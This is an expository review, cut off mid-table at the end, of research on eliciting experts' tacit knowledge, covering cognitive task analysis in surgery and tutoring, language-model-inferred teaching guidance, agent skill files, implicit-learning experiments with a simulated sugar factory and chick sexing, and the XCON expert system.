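In 1987, Robert Hoffman, a psychologist who studied experts at interpreting aerial photographs, compared methods of drawing out experts' knowledge by how many new and useful statements they produced per minute. Unstructured interviews did poorly. Structured interviews did better, as did tasks in which he limited the expert's time or information. This measure favors methods that produce many statements, even if those statements miss the most important knowledge.

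To study decisions made under pressure, researchers often use the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s through work with fire commanders. The expert recalls a difficult incident in which their skill made a difference. The interviewer works out a timeline with the expert and marks the points where the expert could have acted differently. For each point, the interviewer then asks what the expert noticed, what they expected and what would have changed their mind.

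Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) used this method with nurses who cared for premature babies. They identified 70 signs of serious infection or bowel disease, 25 of which were not in the medical literature. This comparison with published knowledge, rather than with other interviews, suggests that the method captured some of the unwritten experience Feigenbaum had described, but it does not show that all 25 signs were reliable.

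Clark's group and its students have tested a cheaper form of their method. In the full form, the analyst interviews three experts independently and then has the results reviewed. In the cheaper form, the analyst interviews one expert, and other experts correct and extend that account. Jury describes three comparisons of the two forms, which gave different results. With US Army recruiters, Flynn found that the cheaper form captured more decisions in 67% less time and at 70% less cost. With teachers of reading in special education, Zepeda-McZeal found that the full form captured more actions and decisions. Jury's own comparison, on the teaching of essay writing, was inconclusive about efficiency. Jury assigned only three teachers to each form, not counting those who checked the results, so one unusually articulate teacher could have decided the outcome.

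Researchers still rarely compare the methods, partly because of how they classify them. Yates and Feldon point out that most classifications group methods by what the interviewer does rather than by the kind of knowledge they elicit, so it is hard to tell which methods are alternatives. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, found that 23 of 35 studies of expert decision-making used the critical decision method. Only two studies in the whole review compared interviews with a gold standard.

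Some researchers have tried to make cognitive task analysis easier to use. In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, Militello (2026) looks back on more than 30 years of this work. Learning the critical decision method had usually required a long apprenticeship, so Militello and Robert Hutton published a simpler set of methods in 1998 for people with no training in cognitive psychology. The interviewer first draws a diagram of the task with the expert, then asks for examples of expertise in action, and finally takes the expert through a simulated incident. Other researchers have since used and adapted these methods in many fields.

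### Whether trainees learn more

Campbell and colleagues tested their cricothyrotomy procedure on 26 residents and medical students. Twelve learned from materials based on the CTA, and fourteen had the usual lecture. Both groups saw a demonstration and practised on a model with guidance. Five surgeons then watched each trainee perform the operation on a model, without knowing which group the trainee was in. The CTA group averaged 17.75 points out of 19, and the lecture group averaged 15.14 (*p* = 0.006). The groups did not differ significantly on a test of their knowledge of the procedure.

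This trial favoured the CTA group in two ways. The researchers derived the examiners' checklist and the trainees' practice aid from the same analysis, so the CTA group had studied almost exactly what the examiners would mark. The group's instructor was also one of the surgeons whose interviews had produced the procedure. The result is still useful, because the checklist lists steps that matter to a patient, such as testing the tube and securing it afterwards.

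Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, reviewed 12 studies, including Campbell's, with 327 participants in total. They expressed the benefit in standard deviations so they could combine trials that used different tests. Surgical trainees who had CTA-based training scored 1.36 standard deviations higher on knowledge and 2.06 higher on technique than those with conventional training. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average CTA trainee scored higher on technique than about 98% of conventionally trained trainees.

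Such a large effect from a change in teaching materials deserves some suspicion. Each figure combines only four trials, and the true average for technique could plausibly be anywhere from 1.17 to 2.96. The reviewers also had some concern about bias, because the trials' plans were not available and researchers might have reported only their better results. Two studies that tested technique only in medical students found no significant benefit. The reviewers suggested that beginners need some surgical experience before they can use detailed advice about decisions. Only one study, in which residents inserted tubes into large veins, reported outcomes for patients. There were no complications in the CTA group and two in the other, too few to establish a difference.

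Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013) combined studies from a wider range of fields, including the military, and found an average benefit of about 0.87 standard deviations, which is still large but less than half the surgical figure for technique. The benefit varied considerably with the setting and the type of CTA. According to Jury, it was greatest for PARI, in which experts work in pairs on realistic problems and explain, for each action, what led up to it, what they did, what resulted and how they interpreted the result.

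None of these averages isolates the value of the steps experts leave out. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, note that the CTA groups in earlier studies received different content and, often, better-designed courses. A course that sets out every step and decision in order might help trainees even if an expert had written it without an interview. To separate the effects of content and design, researchers would have to put an expert's unaided account and a CTA account into courses of identical design.

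Militello applied the method to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Her team collected physicians' accounts of real cases at a children's hospital and used them to write scenarios for a training simulator. She reports that the training improved both recognition of sepsis and patient outcomes.

### Wrong accounts as well as incomplete ones

Training can succeed even if the experts do not follow the procedure they helped write, because trainees only need steps that work. The omission studies cannot detect a mismatch between the procedure and what the experts do, because they compare one set of statements with another.

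Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, compared researchers' explanations of how they solved problems with how they had actually solved them. The researchers, who had different amounts of expertise, designed simulated experiments and analysed the data. Their explanations were largely inaccurate, and inaccurate statements were more frequent where the researchers did more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model or assessing a situation.

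This is evidence for the third claim about the bottleneck, that experts state rules they do not use. The task involves much more reasoning and less manual work than surgery.

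## Maths tutors: the method they describe and the method inferred from their replies

Feldon found that researchers often misdescribed how they solved a problem. Tutoring allows a similar comparison, because a tutor's written reply to a wrong answer stays on record and researchers can ask experienced tutors how they decide what to write. *Large Language Models Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared a method that maths teachers described in interviews with one that GPT-4o inferred from teachers' replies. GPT-4o is a language model, a neural network that is trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions.

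Both the model and human novices wrote slightly better replies with the inferred method. This is fair evidence that GPT-4o produced useful advice, but the experiment did not test whether the advice describes what the teachers do.

### Three steps from four teachers

In *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used cognitive task analysis to develop the first method with four maths teachers. They worked from online chats between novice tutors and American children in grades one to five. Two of the teachers rewrote the novices' replies to wrong answers and met the researchers every week to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. The other two then tried the method and had no trouble.

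The method has three steps, each with a list of 7 to 11 options. The tutor first decides what kind of error the pupil has made, such as a guess or a careless slip. Next, the tutor picks a strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question. Finally, the tutor identifies the purpose of that strategy, such as motivating the pupil or finding out what went wrong.

Wang and colleagues also published 700 of the conversations, each with the novice's original reply and an experienced teacher's alternative. In one, the pupil was asked how many cookies Mike had left after eating three of his four, and answered ten. The novice praised the attempt and awarded a point for responding. The teacher also praised it, then suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three Mike ate.

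To test how much the choices matter, Wang and colleagues had an earlier model, GPT-4, write replies. Other teachers compared each reply with the novice's on a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant much better. The experienced teachers' replies averaged 1.02. GPT-4's averaged 0.51 with no method, 0.83 with the teachers' choices for that pupil, 0.84 when it chose from the lists itself, and 0.26 with random choices. A tutor who chooses badly from the lists may therefore do worse than one who has never seen them, and the method contains no rules for choosing.

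### Five conditions, two studies

Cho and colleagues treated the three steps as the best account experts could give of their own method. They then asked GPT-4o to "extract the thinking process of expert math teachers" under three conditions. In the first, it saw no conversations and relied on its training. In the second, it first read 320 conversations, each with the novice's and the teacher's reply. In the third, it read the same conversations, but its answer had to have three steps, like the teachers' method. The other two conditions were the teachers' method and no guidance.

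In the first study, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to mistakes in 122 conversations it had not read. It also scored the replies out of 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded. Its guidance varied slightly between attempts, so the researchers generated each kind ten times and averaged the results.

In the second study, 456 people who had never taught or tutored maths each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o also scored these replies, and the researchers compared each score with the score for an experienced teacher's reply to the same mistake.

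| Guidance | Model's replies: points gained over no guidance | Novices' replies: points behind the teachers | Number of novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.685 | 99 |
| Teachers' stated method | 0.470 | 0.313 | 87 |
| GPT-4o's, without conversations | 0.432 | 0.378 | 85 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, in three steps | 0.622 | 0.365 | 94 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, in any form | 0.716 | −0.116 | 91 |

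In the first study, the unrestricted guidance from conversations beat the teachers' stated method by 0.246 points (95% confidence interval 0.111 to 0.381). In the second, novices given this guidance scored slightly higher than the teachers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The table averages all three scores. The second study's main analysis used only two, leaving out how human the replies sounded. On those two scores, the gap between novices and teachers was 0.517 points smaller with GPT-4o's guidance than with the teachers' method, or 0.413 points smaller in a simpler regression. These effects are modest on a ten-point scale but plausible for a few minutes' reading.

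In one example, a tutor had asked for the value of 6 × 9 + 2, and the pupil had answered 99. Without guidance, GPT-4o worked through the calculation and gave the answer, 56. With guidance, it asked the pupil to work out 6 times 9 and then add 2. The second reply fitted the scoring instructions better, because Cho and colleagues had added to Wang's definition of usefulness that tutors should lead pupils to correct themselves rather than give them the answer.

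### Kinder replies

GPT-4o's guidance made the model's replies more caring and more human-sounding than the teachers' method did, and it made the novices' replies more caring. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either study. A June 2026 draft had reported a significant advantage in usefulness in the first study, but it was no longer significant after the researchers revised their analysis in October.

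The wording of the guidance probably explains this. The second of GPT-4o's eight steps is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and the last is to end with encouragement. In the teachers' method, encouraging the pupil is one of eleven strategies and motivating the pupil is one of eleven purposes, so a novice could easily pass over both. About 60% of the replies novices wrote with GPT-4o's guidance opened with something like "Great job", compared with about 40% of those they wrote with the guidance GPT-4o produced without reading conversations.

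Opening with praise is easy advice to follow, but it is unlikely to be part of the teachers' tacit knowledge, because the novice tutors on the platform already used stock phrases such as "Good try" to signal a mistake. The novice in the cookie conversation did this too, and the teacher's addition was the drawing.

### Other tips, models and scorers

As a check, Cho and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's guidance with tips for tutors of any subject, taken from a college website. Replies written with these tips scored about as well overall. Replies written with GPT-4o's guidance scored higher on usefulness, by 0.404 and 0.603 points against two sets of tips, but one set scored higher on caring. Tips for teaching writing did worse, even after the researchers swapped in mathematical terms. When GPT-4o could search all 420 conversations set aside for this purpose, instead of reading 320, replies written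 with its guidance scored higher overall than those written with any alternative.

The usefulness scores suggest that GPT-4o learned something about teaching maths from the conversations. But the general tips can match the overall score even though they were not based on these teachers, so that score is a weak measure of how well guidance explains what the teachers do.

The researchers also varied the number of conversations. With one to three, the scores were unstable and no higher than those of the teachers' own replies. With many more, they settled well above that level. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned patterns of decision-making rather than just copying a style. But a style might also take more than three examples to pick up, and guidance written from no conversations seems to have worked better than guidance from one or two.

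With two newer Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, guidance inferred from conversations again beat the teachers' method. But it was not significantly better than guidance the same models wrote without seeing any conversations, so they may have been drawing mostly on general knowledge of teaching. With the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the teachers' method did better than the model's.

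GPT-4o did the main scoring and may have favoured replies based on its own advice. Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, rescored the replies and gave much the same results. Eight people with experience of tutoring maths also rated a sample. Their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on usefulness (0.54). These checks make a serious bias less likely, though a small one could still account for part of a 0.246-point difference. Nobody measured whether pupils learned more.

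### Better advice, or a better explanation?

The paper's title claims that models explain experts better than experts do. If guidance accurately described how the teachers reply, someone who followed it should write similar replies that score about the same. Replies written with GPT-4o's best guidance scored 0.675 points higher than the teachers' own. Replies written with the teachers' stated method were closer, at about 0.43 points higher. Similar scores would not prove that the replies were alike, but higher scores are not evidence that the guidance describes how the teachers reply.

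GPT-4o scored the teachers' replies only 0.04 points above its own unguided ones. In Wang's study, human raters rated the teachers' replies far higher than GPT-4's. The two studies used different models and criteria, so the results do not strictly conflict, but they suggest that GPT-4o's scores missed some of what other teachers value.

The comparison also put the teachers' method at a disadvantage. The method came from four people, only two of whom developed it, and other people may have written the replies that GPT-4o read. Wang and colleagues defined each type of error, but the version that Cho and colleagues tested gave only the labels, such as "right-idea" and "imprecise". A novice would find GPT-4o's full sentences much easier to follow. Unlike Jacobsen, who revised his soybean rules after seeing where they failed, the teachers had no chance to revise their method.

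Neither method states when a hint is better than a worked example, or when a pupil needs a simpler question. The random choices in Wang's experiment show how much these decisions matter. GPT-4o's eight steps recommend nearly every strategy for every mistake, so they don't help a tutor choose between them. If the teachers have tacit knowledge, it is probably mostly about which strategy suits which pupil, and GPT-4o did not put that into words either.

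A more direct test would measure fidelity by asking people to use each set of guidance to predict which strategy a teacher chose for each pupil. Wang's data record these choices. Even accurate predictions would leave some doubt about the teachers' reasoning, because experts can take the same action for different reasons, as Yuan argues in the purely theoretical paper *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* (2026).

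### Skill files for AI agents

Engineers are again writing down expert procedures for machines, this time for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. They often use skills, a format Anthropic introduced in 2025. A skill is a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions and sometimes scripts or reference documents. The agent first loads only the skill's name and a short description, and opens the rest if it seems relevant. As in an expert system, the expertise is separate from the program that applies it.

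In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills in public and commercial collections. They tested skills on 87 tasks, each with an automatic check of the result. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills that people had selected and reviewed raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. A typical skill would probably help less, because the researchers chose skills of above-average quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

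Some of the largest gains came from published knowledge. Agents identifying flood risks from river records passed 1.9% of the time without a skill and 68.5% with one that named the statistical distribution US government hydrologists use. Feigenbaum expected engineers to find this kind of knowledge in a library, so the gain is little evidence that skills capture what experts find hard to say.

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills, which a fresh session of the same agent then used.

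| Agent and model | No skill | Skill written by the model | Skill selected by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Skills the models wrote themselves made all three agents perform worse. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that such skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 percentage points on an earlier version of the benchmark. The column for human-written skills may include some machine-written text, since only the task instructions were screened for it.

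The models may have failed for reasons other than being unable to describe a good procedure. In ten of twelve Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened the skill. In another task, the model had written that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and agents using its script got a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. The selected skill contained a warning against this assumption, although the benchmark's makers later accepted the millimetre reading as well.

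The models also had to write their skills without solving the task first. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the models wrote each skill for a task they had just seen and used it immediately, whereas a reusable skill has to be ready before the task is known. Experts are in a very different position because they describe skills they have already practised.

Practice seems to make a large difference. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent try tasks with a skill, work out why it failed and revise the skill, while a separate reviewer rejected empty changes. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, the model GPT-6 Luna passed 45.5% with no skill, 42.9% with skills it wrote without practice, 56.4% with skills selected by people and 60.7% with the revised skills. The agent had also improved its own instructions for revising skills, and without that step the pass rate was 55.9%.

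The people's skills were not revised in this way, so this comparison resembles the one between Jacobsen's first rules and the induced rules. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores from different versions of SkillsBench because the tasks have changed, but Tao's study tested every method on the same tasks.

### Models that question experts

Other researchers use language models to help with elicitation. *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) describes a system in which an expert makes claims about a subject and a model looks for contradictions among them, which gives the expert something specific to respond to. The expert can withdraw a claim, refine it or deny that there is a contradiction. Only contradictions that the expert accepts enter the knowledge base, as rules about which positions cannot be held together.

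Allen tried this in a single session on PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for recording where data came from. The session brought out issues that matched design decisions documented elsewhere. The model's training data may have covered them, so a field with little written expertise would be a harder test. The expert can reject a false objection but may not notice a contradiction that the model misses.

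Allen argues that expert knowledge has no definite form until people express and defend it, so the dialogue partly creates the rules it records. Engineers who preferred building models to extracting knowledge held a similar view.

*Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes a more traditional approach for energy companies that are losing experienced staff. Experts would give recorded interviews and think aloud while solving problems. A language model would sort the transcripts into facts, rules of thumb, warning signs and good practice, and staff could then query the collection. Cervera has not yet tested the system but hopes that experts will rate more than 85% of its answers as accurate. Their ratings would reveal answers that misrepresent what they said, but not mistakes they made about their own methods, because they would probably approve those mistakes when they read them back.

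## A simulated factory and day-old chicks: why skilled people may be unable to describe their skill

The surgeons and maths teachers had practised for years before anyone asked them how they worked, so it was too late to find out whether they had once been able to state the missing steps. Psychologists can avoid this problem by teaching people a new skill in the laboratory, using a task whose rule the experimenter already knows. Berry and Broadbent (1984) did this with a simulated sugar factory in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*. Psychologists can also look for the rule behind an existing skill, teach it to beginners and see how well they do. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) did this in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, which studied the skill of people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex.

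### Four explanations

Experts may once have been able to state the steps but lost that ability as practice made the skill automatic. Anderson's theory allows for this, and Sullivan and colleagues concluded that it had happened to the surgeons they studied. If this explanation is right, learners should describe the steps well at first and less well as they improve.

People may instead learn from cases and never have a rule to forget. The psychologist Gordon Logan proposed in 1988 that people start with a general procedure but come to rely on memorised answers to particular problems. A learner might skip the general procedure and only remember what worked. Such a person should do well on familiar cases and badly on new ones, even when one rule covers both, and would never be able to state the rule.

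Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that only beginners follow rules, while experts see what kind of situation they are in and respond at once. In their view, experts pressed by an engineer for rules recite the ones they learned as beginners and no longer use. The brothers therefore expected people and programs that follow stated rules to become competent but never expert. They had the chess master Julio Kaplan add up numbers, at about one a second, while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own, so he was probably not reasoning out each move. But the result also fits Anderson's account, since Kaplan could have applied production rules automatically while doing the sums.

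The sociologist Harry Collins offers a fourth explanation, that much of the knowledge people call tacit could be put into words. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he points out that people may keep it secret, not realise what others need to be told, or be able to convey it only by pointing at something. In the early 1970s, Collins followed laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working one. If this explanation is right, a better question or an outside observer should bring out the missing knowledge.

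Collins also thinks that some knowledge belongs to a community rather than to any one person. A machine could balance a bicycle by Polanyi's formula, but riding in traffic depends on conventions that vary by place and change over time. One expert's list of rules would soon become inadequate, and a newcomer would have to learn the conventions by living among people who know them.

Michie's claim that experts can describe less of a skill the more complex it is fits all four explanations. To choose among them, researchers need to know when a learner can describe the skill, which cases the learner can handle, and what kind of question brings out an answer.

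### Managing the sugar factory

Each participant in the sugar experiment managed an imaginary factory. On every turn they chose how many workers to employ, from 100 to 1,200, and then saw how much sugar the factory had produced. They had to reach a target output and stay there. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the equation that determined the output:

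*P*ₜ = 2*W*ₜ − *P*ₜ₋₁

*W*ₜ is the number of workers in hundreds, *P*ₜ is the new output in thousands of tons, and *P*ₜ₋₁ is the output on the previous turn. Output could not go below 1,000 tons or above 12,000. On about two-thirds of turns, the program also added or subtracted 1,000 tons at random. Without these random changes, four turns might go like this:

| Turn | Previous output (tons) | Workers | Calculation | New output (tons) |
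|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 800 | 2 × 8 − 6 = 10 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 800 | 2 × 8 − 10 = 6 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 700 | 2 × 7 − 6 = 8 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 800 | 2 × 8 − 8 = 8 | 8,000 |

The same 800 workers produce three different amounts of sugar, which makes the rule hard to spot. Yet a good strategy is easy to state. To reach a target of 9,000 tons, the manager should set the workforce, in hundreds, about halfway between the previous output, in thousands of tons, and nine. The experimenters counted anything from 8,000 to 10,000 tons as on target. A manager who followed this strategy would be on target in about 25 turns out of 30, despite the random changes.

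Berry and Broadbent used the factory and a second task with the same equation, in which participants tried to make a simulated person on the computer friendly. In the first experiment, participants were on target significantly more often in their second block of 30 turns than in their first. But they answered written questions about the system no better after the second block than after the first. A typical question gave the current workforce as 600 and the output as 6,000 tons, and asked what would happen with 900 workers. (The answer is 12,000 tons.)

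In another experiment, one group completed two blocks of turns with nothing in between. A second group received a verbal explanation between the blocks that in effect described the equation. The instructed group answered more questions correctly but controlled the system no better. Instruction improved control when participants also had to think aloud while they worked, but thinking aloud had no effect without instruction.

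When the researchers asked participants to write down how they had managed the task, many left the page blank and protested that they were "unable to put it into words". Others wrote only that they had raised and lowered the workforce to change the amount of sugar (Dienes and Berry, 1997, *Implicit learning*). Broadbent and his colleagues came to believe that people learn in two ways, one deliberate and reportable, the other passive and hard to report.

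The effect of instruction fits Anderson's distinction between declarative and procedural knowledge. Participants could repeat the explanation but did not apply it until thinking aloud made them attend to it. The effect of practice does not fit the idea that people lose the ability to describe what they do as they become skilled, because these participants could not describe it well to begin with.

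### What the questions missed

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, argue that failing such a questionnaire is weak evidence of unconscious knowledge. They say a test must cover the information people actually use and be sensitive enough to detect everything they consciously know.

Experiments from the 1950s show how a test can fail the first condition. Participants said any words they liked, and the experimenter murmured approval after every plural noun. They began to produce more plurals but could not say what had earned the approval. In 1961 Don Dulany showed that they had their own theory, that they should stay within one category of things. Someone who had won approval for "emeralds" and stayed with jewels would probably say another plural next, such as "rubies". The participants knew the rule they were following, but the experimenter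 asked about a different one.

Something similar may have happened in the sugar factory. A participant could do fairly well by remembering that hiring 700 workers had been successful when output was 6,000 tons, but this memory would not help them answer a question about 900 workers. Shanks and St. John suggest that participants learned many such pairs of situation and response, and might have reported them if asked.

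Dienes and Berry describe a 1989 experiment by Marescaux, Luc and Karnas that supports this. After 60 turns, participants had to say how many workers they would hire in various situations. They did better when the situations came from their own session and the target was the one they had practised with. When they saw a situation they had previously handled correctly, they repeated their earlier answer 57% of the time.

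Another possible explanation is that the questions reversed the task. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, note that a practised production rule works in one direction. People who practise working out what computer code will do get much better at that than at writing code to produce a given result. In the sugar factory task, participants started from the desired output and chose the number of workers, while in the questionnaire they were given the number of workers and had to work out the output. But when Dianne Berry asked participants to choose the number of workers in situations that did not come from their own sessions, they still did no better than chance. Remembered cases explain this result better than a general rule that works in one direction.

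Good managers may have had less chance to learn the answers. Berry and Broadbent had found that people who controlled the system better tended to answer fewer questions correctly. Buchner and colleagues suggested that someone who stays on target sees only a small part of the factory's behaviour. In their experiment with 38 students, those who saw more combinations of workforce and output in the second block tended to spend fewer turns on target (correlation −0.40) but answer more questions correctly (0.37).

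A second experiment only partly supported this explanation. On average, participants whose target kept changing saw more combinations than those with a fixed target (39.5 against 31.1), but answered fewer of the 24 questions about the system correctly (8.2 against 9.7).

The students in the first experiment also had little skill to describe. They were on target in only 7.6 of the first 30 turns and 9.1 of the second 30, far below the about 25 that the halfway strategy would give. Berry and Broadbent's participants did somewhat better, but people at this level are poor substitutes for experts such as surgeons.

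Questionnaire scores can also miss changes in what people believe. Sanderson (1989), in *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance*, examined when skill and verbal knowledge go together. Participants often start with firm but mistaken ideas about how a system works, and may revise them a good deal before their answers become more accurate. In a transport-system task, what participants said changed considerably while their overall accuracy rose only slightly.

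Other researchers used a more generous test, in which learners wrote instructions for a partner. In a 1989 study by Stanley, Mathews and colleagues, learners did this after each block of ten turns. When a learner's control suddenly improved, their instructions did not start to help partners until about four blocks later. *The effects of learning goals on implicit and explicit learning* (Geddes, 1997) reports that with the simulated person, learners needed more than 570 turns before their instructions were useful.

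In this task, people became better at describing their skill as they practised. Anderson's theory and Waterman's paradox predict the opposite, although a few hundred turns are too few to show what happens after ten years.

People's goals also mattered. Geddes told some participants to look for the pattern behind the simulated person's behaviour instead of aiming for a particular response. They could state the rule afterwards, although the rule was no simpler than before. Participants who had to reach a target seem to have memorised cases.

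Overall, the sugar factory task best supports the view that people learn from cases. Taatgen and Wallach agree in *Whether Skill Acquisition is Rule or Instance Based*, but they think people learn the task this way because the factory's rule is so hard to discover. When people can find a rule, or a teacher provides one, as in surgery, they may well start from statements rather than cases.

It is less clear whether participants could have listed the cases they remembered. Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, concludes that people have conscious access to what they learn in the factory. But Dienes and Fahey, in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, found that people did better in situations they had met before, whether or not they recognised them. People are unlikely to list a case they do not recognise, so this finding is better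 evidence of knowledge they cannot report than the original questionnaire was.

### Sorting day-old chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before spending money on feed, but obvious differences such as the rooster's comb appear only after about a month. In the 1920s, Japanese researchers found that the sexes differ in a tiny bump, the bead, inside the chick's vent. Professional sexers squeeze the vent open, look for about half a second, and sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) reports that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide and say they just see that a chick is male or female.

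Irving Biederman, a psychologist who studied how people recognise objects, had tried on and off for almost twenty years to work out the difference from a set of 18 published photographs. He then read a newspaper article about Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. Biederman and Shiffrar watched Carlson at work, interviewed him, and asked him to circle the important part of each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that this was how to tell the sexes apart.

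The rule fit on one sheet of instructions, which took about a minute to read. The sheet described how to find the bead from the two large lobes near the bottom of the picture. A male's bead looks round, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's looks flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Students and faculty with no experience of chicks judged the 18 photographs, half of which showed males. One group then read the instructions before judging the photographs again in a different order, and another group tried again without instructions. Five professionals with an average of 24 years' experience judged the same photographs.

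| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Beginners without instructions | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

The professionals did much worse than they do at work, partly because the photographs over-represented rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the results by how often each type occurs, the professionals scored 84.1% and the instructed beginners 89.8%. The professionals were also used to squeezing a live chick to see how the bead changed shape, and none of them had seen photographs of chick genitals before.

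The beginners also came to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on individual photographs rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 after. In one photograph of a female, the camera angle made the hollow bead appear to bulge, and all five professionals called the chick male. Apparently the professionals were also judging by shape, at least in photographs.

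This result supports Collins's explanation, because a few well-chosen questions and outside help produced a rule that novices could use. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none remembered seeing a simple diagram during training, when they sorted live birds while an expert checked their decisions. Biederman and Shiffrar did not report asking the professionals to write out their own rules, so the study does not show how much of the rule they could have stated without help.

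The rule conveyed less of the professional skill than the scores suggest. The sexers estimated that it took them 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, but between two and six years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. They spent much of that extra time learning rare types. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid a cent for each correct decision and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At 95% accuracy, a sexer would have earned 95 cents per hundred chicks and owed $1.75 for the five mistakes.

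The sexers said they looked at the bead but also matched chicks to types they knew. One counted 45 types of each sex, and another had heard there were more than 1,000. Biederman and Shiffrar think that the simple contrast in the bead's shape is enough to sex most chicks, and that sexers rely on remembered types when the shape is unclear. If so, much of the long training is spent learning from cases, although an album of labelled photographs might shorten it.

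The Dreyfus brothers would expect people who follow a rule to fall short of experts. The beginners did better than the experts on the photographs, but nobody tested them in a hatchery. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that the beginners would match professionals there, because the job also requires skilled hands. The experiment therefore counts against the claim that a rule cannot capture what experts see, but it does not show that a rule-follower could do the whole job.

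### When people cannot say how they do it

Experts may be able to answer some questions about their skill but not others. People often recognise things they could not recall unaided, and Carlson could point to the right part of a photograph, which is easier than composing a rule. A researcher should at least try specific cases, pictures and comparisons before concluding that someone cannot state what they know. Shanks and St. John also recommend having the person teach a partner. If the partner then performs as well as the teacher, the teacher has put enough of the skill into words.

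Even if no question gets a skilled person to state the rule, someone else may be able to state it. The sugar factory's equation existed before any participant struggled to describe it, and Biederman's twenty years of failure did not mean the photographs contained no simple difference. To show that a rule cannot be stated, a researcher would have to rule out descriptions nobody has thought of yet.

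However, the rule an outsider finds may not be the one the expert uses. The halfway strategy would beat nearly every participant in the sugar factory, but their answers suggest that most of them were remembering cases.

Neither experiment tests Collins's idea that communities hold some knowledge. The factory's equation stayed the same whatever people thought of it, and a chick's sex does not depend on convention. Surgery and teaching are more likely to involve knowledge of this kind, because what counts as good work depends partly on standards each profession sets and revises.

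## From rule bases to neural networks, and the first attempts to get rules back out

Skilled people seem to learn much of their work from cases, and by the 2010s the most successful programs for recognising images and translating text did too. These programs were neural networks, which combine their inputs using many numerical weights and adjust the weights until the answers fit a set of examples. The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck gave engineers good reason to want them, but it does not explain why they took so long to develop. Expert systems had other problems too, and XCON, the most famous industrial one, suffered more from the cost of upkeep than from experts who could not explain what they knew.

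### XCON's growing rule base

XCON, which its builders called R1, configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers choose their own parts, so some orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that did not work together. Polit explains in *R1 And Beyond* that technical editors checked the orders by hand. This held up production, and many attempts to automate the work had failed.

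John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the first version and describes its early history in *The Formative Years*. A Digital engineer had already divided the task into smaller ones and gave McDermott two detailed manuals. Using these and a few telephone calls, McDermott wrote about 250 rules in three months of work, enough to configure simple orders correctly.

McDermott guessed that the program now had about half the knowledge it needed. To find the rest, he showed its output to Digital's experts and discussed whatever they thought was wrong. Each discussion usually produced several rules, one to correct the mistake and others that the expert associated with the same situation. Five months later the program had about 750 rules. Only a third of them had been in the first version, which handled the basic task, and the rest covered special cases.

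Six experts then checked the program's work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten involved details too fine for the people who normally did the job to work out. The effort had taken less than one person-year. XCON's experts left out a great deal at first, as surgeons do when they teach, but they supplied it quickly once they saw a faulty configuration.

Digital began using XCON regularly in January 1980, and the rule base kept growing. The June 1980 rule count comes from McDermott's *R1* (1980), and the last count in the table comes from Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987).

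| Date | Approximate number of rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
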